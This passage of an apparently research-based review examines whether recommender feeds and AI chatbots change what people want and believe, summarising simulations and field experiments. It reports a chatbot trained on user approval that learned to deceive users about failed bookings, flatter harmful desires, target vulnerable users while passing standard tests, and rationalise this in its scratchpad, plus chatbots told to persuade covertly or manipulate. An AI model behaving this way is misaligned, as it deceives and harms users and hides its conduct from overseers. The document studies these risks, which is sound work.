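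$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi} - x_t \cdot u_t^{safe}\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user picks, $u_t^{\pi}$ is the user's preferences under the new recommender, and $u_t^{safe}$ is their preferences in the comparison. The gap is large when the items suit the preferences the recommender has produced much better than those the user would otherwise have had.

In simulation, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning scored 35% worse than a myopic one on the paper's evaluation. The myopic one scored 40% worse than a recommender trained with a penalty for shifting preferences. So myopia reduced the influence but didn't remove it, as the clickbait example suggests. According to the paper, nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence real recommenders have.

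### Chatbots trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) moved from toy recommenders to a language model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned harmful behavior in all four settings they tried.

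| Setting | What tended to earn approval | What the chatbot learned to do | What this could change in the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | Encourage the desire | It may strengthen a desire the user already has |
| Booking a ticket | No mention that the booking had failed | Report success, or talk the user out of the trip | Beliefs about the booking, or plans to travel |
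| Advice about a harmful act | A pleasant first experience of the act | Leave out the risks | Behavior, and perhaps later preferences |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | Possibly confidence in an existing view |

The chatbot also learned to target particular users. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot identified these users from cues in their background and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. A study that averages over all users could easily miss an effect like this.

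Williams and colleagues tried to fix the problem, with mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, reduced the harmful behavior only a little. They also used a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped false claims of success, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

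When the researchers gave the chatbot a private scratchpad to reason in, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, but a developer who searched the scratchpad for a stated plan to harm people would usually have found none.

This is strong evidence that training on approval can teach a model to exploit people's weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that such training changes what people want. The simulated conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and most of the harm came from flattering existing desires or hiding facts. The advice setting comes closest to preference shaping, because the chatbot led hesitant users to try something they then enjoyed, but Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic. They also found no significant increase in harm with horizons of up to ten steps.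 They attribute this to unstable training, so the result doesn't show that longer horizons are safe.

### Do deployed systems plan far ahead?

Some recommenders plan beyond the next click. Besides YouTube's work on longer horizons, Carroll and colleagues cite a project that used reinforcement learning to improve user retention on a very large short-video service. They add that a system can end up with a long horizon even if its designers think of it as myopic.

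Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube's 2016 recommender, which chose each video according to how long it expected the user to keep watching in that session. It picked one video at a time, but its prediction included that video's effect on what the user would watch next. A company that deploys such a system and retrains it on the results is improving the whole sequence of recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning. Real recommenders meet this condition only roughly, because predictions are noisy, users and videos change, and other rules filter and reorder the results.

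So a company can't rule out long-range influence just by saying it doesn't use reinforcement learning. It is more useful to ask what the company measures and over how long. Session watch time covers a single visit, but a lasting change in what someone wants might take months or years. A retention target covers more of that period.

Assistants seem to be trained toward shorter-term goals. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to improve users' well-being, describes current training as favoring replies that feel supportive in the moment. Retention goals and usage-based pricing reinforce this, and companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes. Assistants are therefore closer to the clickbait example than to a system that works to change Bob for the sake of later reward. They may still change people, but more likely as a side effect that training doesn't take into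 account.

### Do simulated users resemble people?

In all of these simulations, researchers decided how users would respond. Krueger and colleagues made interest rise with exposure, Kasirzadeh and Evans made partisans react against the other side, and Williams and colleagues made some users reward bad advice. The results show what training does when users have such weaknesses, but not how common the weaknesses are in real people. This limit matters less for Williams and colleagues, whose result needs only a small minority of vulnerable users. That makes harm to a few people plausible, but an argument about elections usually needs a change in many more.

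Newer simulators learn from real behavior. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a language model on large engagement logs to predict five kinds of user response. The trained model scored 7.21 points higher than its base model on a measure that weights rare and common responses equally. Its predictions also improved as the length of each user's history increased from 10 to 150.

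This makes simulated users click more like real ones. It doesn't show that the simulator can predict how a person's tastes would change after a year with a different feed, and preference shaping depends on that.

Better user simulators could also make it easier for a system to learn to influence people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, a study of language models that compete for audiences, El and Zou (2025) note growing evidence that training models on simulated users is promising. A company that trains this way can simulate months of use without waiting for real customers. If the simulated users change realistically, the software can learn how to change them. The same simulator could help the company forecast and penalize those changes, as Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022.

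### Can product testing have the same effect?

Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, which favored programs that benefited from their own past influence, even though none of the programs planned ahead. They didn't study A/B tests, in which companies compare rival versions of a product, but those tests work in a similar way.

Bob's example shows how this could happen. Suppose a company tests two versions of a feed on two groups of people like Bob. One version always shows conspiracy theories and the other never does. If the company compares total scores after two steps, the harmless version wins by 20 to 0, but after three steps the conspiracy version wins by 100 to 30. Neither version plans anything, but the length of the test determines which one wins, as the planning horizon would for a system that plans.

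Companies that look only at the latest results could pick the conspiracy version even sooner. At the second step alone, it earns 100 points and its rival earns 10, because the points it gave up to convert Bob were counted at the first step. Krueger and colleagues propose a similar mechanism to explain how their cooperating programs survive.

A real test would have this effect only if someone tried a version that changes users and the change appeared before the test ended. A two-week trial would miss a preference that takes a year to form, but a long series of trials could still build up small changes. The original Bobs might also quit after the first push, and the conspiracy version would then fail or keep only the users who liked it from the start.

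Average engagement can rise because less interested users leave, even if no individual's wants have changed. In the toy news site built by Krueger and colleagues, readers became less likely to use the site when its top article didn't interest them, and the audience typically narrowed to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. The same could happen at a real company, so researchers have to follow the same people over time, including those who leave, to tell whether their wants have changed.

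## Do recommender systems change what people want?

Field experiments test recommender systems on real people instead of simulated ones. Researchers give a random group of users a different feed, let the rest keep their usual one, and compare the two groups afterwards. These experiments show that recommender systems change what people see and watch, and a few found small changes in political opinion, but hardly any measured what people want.

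### Facebook and Instagram in 2018 and 2020

The bluntest test is to remove the platform. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. A second deactivation experiment, during the 2020 US election, reduced net votes for Donald Trump, but the result did not meet the significance threshold its researchers had set in advance. People who leave Facebook lose their friends' posts and arguments along with the algorithm, so neither experiment shows what the algorithm contributed.

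In 2020, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test the effects of the platforms' feed algorithms. They moved a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023) reports that over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. But there was no significant change in their political knowledge, their views on issues or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other one.

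Two companion experiments changed the content of the feed instead. One removed reshared posts, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. In the other, Facebook cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for three months, as one of the researchers describes in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. Neither had a detectable effect on political attitudes.

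### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments took the algorithm away from people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues also tested what happens when people start using an algorithmic feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Beforehand, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so some people in each group had to switch.

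The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 55th percentile.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Priority given to conservative policy issues | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
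| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Turning the algorithm on moved opinions to the right, but turning it off didn't move them back. None of the effects in the last column is statistically significant. A small sample can't explain this, because about 3,800 people took part in the comparison for turning the algorithm off and only about 1,200 in the one for turning it on.

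Gauthier and colleagues think part of the explanation is whom people follow. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and 58% fewer posts from news organizations, and people who turned it on began to follow conservative activists. Someone who then returns to the chronological feed still sees those activists' posts. By the end, people who had turned the algorithm on had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had kept the chronological feed throughout. Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed have different personalities and react differently. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits but couldn't rule this out.

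One of these outcomes, how participants ranked policy areas by priority, comes close to measuring preferences. Participants who turned the algorithm on were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. But someone who sees more posts about crime may rank it higher only because they now believe it is rising.

It's also unclear whether the shift served X's owner, Elon Musk. He endorsed Trump about a year after the experiment, so a move to the right may have suited him. But an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favored right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk bought the company.

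### Reranking hostile posts

Other researchers have used browser extensions to apply their own rankings to people's feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, had a language model pick out posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. They moved these posts down some users' feeds and added more of them to other users' feeds. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the experiment, which lasted ten days and left feeds unchanged for the first three.

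Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw less hostility ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness changed while people used the feed, but the researchers found no significant difference in a survey afterwards. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalizing from the size of these effects, because the participants had very political feeds and the election campaign was at its most heated.

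Piccardi and colleagues initially reported no significant change in engagement. But The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with the less hostile feed spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. If so, a company that ranks posts by engagement has some reason to keep the hostility.

In a later and much longer trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankings meant to improve relations between political groups. The trial ran on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 participants. On average, the rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.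 Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X, so making a feed less divisive doesn't always reduce the time people spend on it.

### YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments about gun control and the minimum wage with 8,883 people. In three of the experiments, some participants got recommendations that mostly shared the slant of the video they had just watched, while others got an even mix. Participants chose up to five videos and watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, from Penn's Computational Social Science Lab.

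The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but barely changed their political attitudes. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory by showing some people increasingly extreme videos, which also had little effect. The researchers caution that they didn't test long-term exposure and could have missed effects on a small number of vulnerable people.

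*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) reports a month-long experiment on the real site with 2,142 frequent users. For two weeks, a browser extension secretly played news videos in a background tab for some of them, so that YouTube's algorithm would treat them as interested in news. YouTube recommended more news to these people and they watched more of it, even after the extension stopped. Other participants saw a banner explaining the benefits of news, but it had no detectable effect on what they watched. The extra news didn't change people's beliefs, polarization or support for democratic norms.

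The first group may have acquired a taste for news, or they may have just kept choosing from what they were shown, since YouTube was still recommending more news to them. To test for a change of taste, researchers would have to give both groups the same recommendations at the end and compare what they picked.

### What the trials measured

| Study | Exposure | Behavior | Attitudes and beliefs | Preferences |
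|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Political, untrustworthy and uncivil content | Time and activity | Polarization, political knowledge | Not directly |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Slant and type of posts | Engagement, accounts followed | Views on parties, Trump and Ukraine | Ranking of policy areas |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts | Time, likes, reposts | Warmth toward the other party, emotions | No |
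| Stray and colleagues | Posts seen | Time on each platform | Polarization, trust, well-being | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Slant of recommendations | Videos chosen | Policy views, trust in media | Not directly |
| Yu and colleagues | Recommendations | Videos watched | Beliefs, polarization | No |

"Not directly" in the last column means that researchers asked about policies, and those answers combine what people want with what they believe will work. Even these questions concern politics rather than the product. They don't measure the changes that the argument about feedback depends on, such as a user coming to prefer scrolling to seeing friends, or wanting weaker rules for platforms than she used to.

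*Constructive Alignment* divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A click mostly reveals short-term wants. Someone might watch an extra hour of videos every night and still value sleep as much as before. In that case, the feed has exploited a short-term want without changing her values. If a trial records only her viewing time, researchers can't tell whether her values have changed.

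### Do recommendations narrow people's choices?

A recommender could narrow the range of content each person sees or push everyone toward the same popular items. The evidence for narrowing is mixed. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) describes one study in which a film recommender exposed people to slightly narrower content over time, and another that found no strong evidence of a filter bubble in Google News. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024), one audit of YouTube found a filter bubble, most pronounced for right-leaning users. Another, which covered 800 political channels, found that the algorithm favored mainstream and politically neutral content over extreme content.

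The data from X suggest some convergence in what users see. The median post in the algorithmic feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feeds. Two users who follow completely different people are therefore more likely to see the same popular posts if they both turn the algorithm on.

None of this shows that tastes have narrowed. A man who eats soup every day because the canteen now serves nothing else doesn't necessarily prefer it. But people can come to like what they have been choosing. According to research cited in *Constructive Alignment*, this happens mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) simulates longer-term use of a news recommender with 40,000 real articles. Political polarization grew in the simulation, and adjusting the recommendations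 slowed it. But the readers weren't real, so the result has the same weakness as the simulations of influence incentives.

### What users say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the tweets and asked the user about each one, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

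Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier and more hostile to the other political side. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

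A company that treats time spent as a sign of satisfaction would conclude that users like the political tweets more than they say they do. Market feedback can therefore mislead companies even if nobody's wants have changed. The gap is also some evidence against the strongest version of the worry about preference shaping, that algorithms teach people to want whatever they are served. Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, yet seven years later users rated the political tweets it chose lower than those in their chronological feeds. This evidence is limited because the algorithm had also influenced whom they followed, and so what appeared in their chronological feeds.

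Ranking by what users say they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues made a third feed from the ten tweets each user said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. What people say they want can also depend on how researchers ask. *Constructive Alignment* describes a classic experiment in which people favored a medical treatment more when they read about survival rates than death rates, though the odds were identical.

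Stray and colleagues found a similar conflict. Participants with the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly because of two rankings, one that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. The ranking that added news was also one of only two that clearly reduced polarization.

### What short trials can miss

Switching one person's feed leaves her friends, newspapers and politicians as they were. Suppose the algorithm makes each person who uses it $a$ points more hostile. Suppose it also makes everyone $b$ points more hostile, because politicians and journalists write angrier posts to do well in it. If people would have $h$ points of hostility without the algorithm, a trial that compares its users with non-users finds

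$$(h + a + b) - (h + b) = a$$

The indirect effect cancels out because both groups live in the same society. If the direct effect $a$ is 1 point and the indirect effect $b$ is 4, the trial measures 1 point when the total effect is 5. The trial can also overstate the harm, because $b$ is negative if angry posts provoke a public backlash against hostility.

Nobody has measured $b$ in these experiments. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would reduce polarization more if a platform applied them to everyone, because creators would adapt and less polarized users would share less divisive posts. They couldn't change people's feeds on phones, where most social media use happens, so participants got only part of the treatment.

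A second difficulty is that an effect can outlast its cause. The Meta trials compared people who had just left the algorithm with people still using it. If the algorithm had already changed both groups, they could look the same even if its effect was large. In the same way, comparing smokers with people who quit last month would greatly understate what smoking does to the lungs. The X experiment shows this is a real possibility, since people kept following the accounts the algorithm had introduced them to.

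Short trials also can't show whether an effect builds up. X's effect on political opinion was 0.12 standard deviations after seven weeks. If it grew by that amount every seven weeks, it would reach almost 0.9 in a year, but it would stay at 0.12 if people adjusted once and then stopped.

### The case that the influence is small

Other results make it look unlikely that the effects build up steadily. On X, people who stayed on the algorithmic feed for another seven weeks ended up with about the same opinions as people who left it. If the algorithm had kept pushing people to the right each week, the two groups' opinions should have diverged, unless the accounts they already followed pushed both groups equally. The six-month trial by Stray and colleagues also changed feelings about the parties no more than the ten-day trial by Piccardi and colleagues did, although the two trials used different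 rankings. Stray and colleagues say that users typically take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, so they think their trial probably captured the full effect on individuals.

The Meta trials substantially changed what people saw for three months, and Liu and colleagues made recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own. If recommenders easily changed political views, experiments of this size should have found more than they did. They may have found little partly because users were already looking for partisan content. Milli and colleagues cite research showing that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Anyone who explains every null result by saying that the effect takes longer also needs to say how long, because otherwise no trial could count against the theory.

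Small effects can matter in a close election. Turning on X's algorithm made people 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the investigations into Trump unacceptable. A shift of five voters in 100 would reverse a 54–46 vote, though not the 60–40 vote on AI companions in the earlier example. However, the 5.5-point effect was on only one question, and the algorithm didn't change which party people supported.

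The trials are better evidence about party politics than about wants in general. Gauthier and colleagues note that partisanship and affective polarization are hard to change over short periods. A person's taste in videos, or how she would like to spend an evening, may be much easier to change. Companies have plenty of data on what she watches, but these trials didn't test whether a feed had changed what she would choose given the same options as before.

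## Can AI assistants change political views and actions?

Unlike a feed, which picks from what other people have written, a chatbot can answer each user's objections as they come up. In experiments, a short conversation with a chatbot that argues for a policy moves opinion by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, more than expert human persuaders do. Most of the change fades within months. Eight weeks of covert argument, which is closer to the slow drift that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, hardly changed people's opinions.

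### Nine minutes of argument

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The team had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

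A model told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.3 points. Telling it to fill the conversation with facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Some techniques from psychology, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. The number of checkable claims seemed to matter, since each extra one was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

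Developers' choices in the final stage of training also made a large difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but trained differently in that stage were 3.5 points apart. The researchers estimate that using ten times as much computing power in the initial training adds only about 1.6 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues then deliberately built an influence incentive into a chatbot. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send the top-rated reply from at least 12 candidates. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. A group that wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need the resources of a large AI company.

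The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, according to checks on 466,769 of their claims. So part of the change in opinion came from false beliefs, as it did for Christiano's voter Bob. Accurate information can undo some of that damage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models try to talk 3,996 Americans into or out of conspiracy theories they were unsure about. The models could do both, but later corrections reversed the effect on people they had misled.

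Views on candidates seem harder to move than views on policies. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes an experiment in *Nature* in which more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. Effects were larger in Canada and Poland, but even the American effect was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in 2016 and 2020. In two experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found that current models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But campaign advertisements barely move votes, so a chatbot can be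 more persuasive than they are and still have a small effect.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

A harder test is to compare AI with people who persuade professionally or debate competitively. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems competed against several groups of human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human experts had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues.

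| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
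| AI | Instructions to argue with facts | About 13 |

No individual human reliably beat the AI. Its advantage seems to come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

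Participants were poor at telling which claims were true. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Few people will check each of 37 claims during a 14-minute conversation.

Some of this influence lasts. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. Five to ten months after the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 participants. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

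An effect that fades by the following summer can still help a campaign that reaches voters in the last week before an election. But preference shaping requires a lasting effect, so the important number there is closer to 2 points than to 13. The follow-up came after only one or a few conversations, however, and regular chatbot users have hundreds.

### Signing without changing one's mind

Opinions matter to democratic feedback only if people act on them. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, using real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. The chatbots had instructions to get people to sign without revealing that aim. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a petition page and submitting them. In the first experiment,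 people the chatbots tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who chatted about a neutral topic. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points.

Chatbots that changed more minds did not reliably collect more signatures. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, and the correlation between their effects on opinion and on signing was 0.05. In the second, which compared eight strategies, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant. Presenting many facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a chatbot that could mix all the strategies, including appeals to emotion and concrete plans for when and how to act.

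These correlations compare versions of the chatbot rather than individual people, so they don't mean that people who changed their minds failed to sign. The analysis could also easily have missed a modest link between the two effects. With only eight strategies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and all eight had fairly similar effects on signing. The fact-heavy strategy's poor performance is firmer evidence, because a similar pattern appeared in both experiments.

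Further analysis showed that opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Political scientists call the second effect *mobilization*. If a woman who already wanted better treatment for pigs signs because a chatbot asked her to, she has changed her behavior but still wants the same thing.

Mobilization can still distort feedback. In the earlier example, 60 people in 100 oppose a proposal to leave AI companions for teenagers unregulated, and 40 support it. If half of each side votes, the proposal fails by 30 to 20. If chatbots raise turnout among supporters to 80%, it passes by 32 to 30, even though nobody's preference has changed. Unequal turnout is a familiar problem, though, and there are known ways to deal with it. A poll of all 100 people would still show a majority against the proposal, and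 opponents could organize to raise their own turnout. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that they paid people to take part and that signing a petition takes little effort. Voting usually takes more effort.

AI assistants can also affect actions and beliefs differently outside politics. In *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026), some of about 4,000 Americans spent up to five minutes asking an AI assistant what inflation meant for their spending and saving. The assistant generally advised them to cut back. This advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economics largely unchanged. A company that measured only users' beliefs about inflation would therefore have missed most of the assistant's influence. This means an assistant can alter market feedback without convincing consumers of anything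 about the economy.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these conversations were short, and the chatbot tried to persuade people throughout. The argument about gradual influence concerns people whose views slowly shift while they use an assistant for things like recipes and work emails. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something much closer to this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups and gave them a chatbot for eight weeks. In the first group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on a certain economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot. The third had the ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

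Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because in ordinary life people don't have to sit through a chatbot's arguments.

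For politics, this is the most direct evidence against the gradual version. Its defenders can reply that 1 point every eight weeks would add up. Whether it does depends on how much of the change lasts. Suppose each eight-week period adds $d$ points, and a fraction $k$ of every earlier addition remains. After $n$ periods, the total shift is

$$S_n = d\,[1 + k(n-1)]$$

The table uses the trial's figure of $d = 1$. In the vote on AI companions, 11 converts in 100 were enough to reverse the result.

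| Share of earlier change that lasts | Shift after one year | Time to convert 11 voters in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 6.5 points | About 20 months |
| 14%, as in the contest with human experts | 1.8 points | About 11 years |
| None | 1 point | Never |

The first row would be alarming, but nothing in the follow-up studies supports it. The second assumes that the effect fades as fast as the effect of open arguments, and views that people pick up gradually may last longer. Even so, the argument about gradual influence now needs evidence that covert influence accumulates, because the effect of a single eight-week period is too small to support it.

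A more promising reply is that the effect may have been small because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so it had few chances to persuade them. That would be reassuring about economic policy, but less so about subjects that users bring up every day, such as how to spend an evening, whether to call a friend, or how much to rely on the chatbot itself. People's wants in these areas also matter most to market feedback, and an experiment on economic policy can't establish how easily they change.

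### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that scrutiny, for example by deceiving them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, complains that people often confuse the two. Most of the experiments above measured how much people's views or actions changed, but didn't separate the effects of persuasion from those of manipulation.

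Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure changes in both views and actions in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Their model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a hidden goal in every conversation. In one condition, they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A control group read cards with a similarly one-sided selection of facts. Afterwards, participants could back up their stated view with a commitment in principle and then with money.

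The model used manipulative tactics when told to, and it changed both beliefs and behavior. Results differed between the three subjects and between the countries, so the results of a test on British voters may not apply to Indian patients. How often a model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict its success, so a company could train its assistant to use fewer of them and find that it influenced people just as much.

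Akbulut and colleagues still want to count the tactics, because they consider an attempt to bypass someone's judgment a harm even when it fails. That is a reasonable view of how companies should treat their users. But for the argument about feedback, it matters at least as much whether people's beliefs or actions change, and honest methods can change them too. Akbulut and colleagues' measure of success counts any such change, whether good reasons or tricks caused it.

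### Suggestions while people write

An assistant can influence people without arguing with them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favoring one side. The assistant affected the opinions these people expressed in their posts, and a survey afterwards found that their own views had shifted too.

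*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. Participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw, so they never considered the ones it left out. The paper compares this to the way news organizations influence which issues the public considers important. A writer can agree with every sentence and still finish with a different essay, and perhaps a different opinion, than she would have reached alone. The paper does not claim to have proved cause and effect.

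Of these experiments, the one by Jakesch and colleagues comes closest to the feared loop, because a technology changed what people thought about technology. However, that technology was deliberately biased, and the survey came right after the writing. The trial by Velez and colleagues is a reason for caution about assuming that such an effect would grow over months of use. But someone who uses a writing assistant all day sees its suggestions far more often than she discusses economic policy with a chatbot.

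### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In their 2025 essay on AI as normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". AI's victory over champion debaters doesn't refute this prediction, because people can move a slider from 40 to 53 without acting against their self-interest.

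The contest with human experts also included a test with real money. Professional canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising funds for Save the Children asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised average donations by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected neither effect. Giving a few pence to a children's charity is also hardly acting against one's own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier donation test, arguing that people often give to charity voluntarily.

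An experiment with investments is a better test. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people who chose correctly by almost 30 percentage points. It had just as much influence when participants thought a bank had provided it and knew the bank had an interest in their choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive to promote a fund also steered people toward it, but significantly less effectively.

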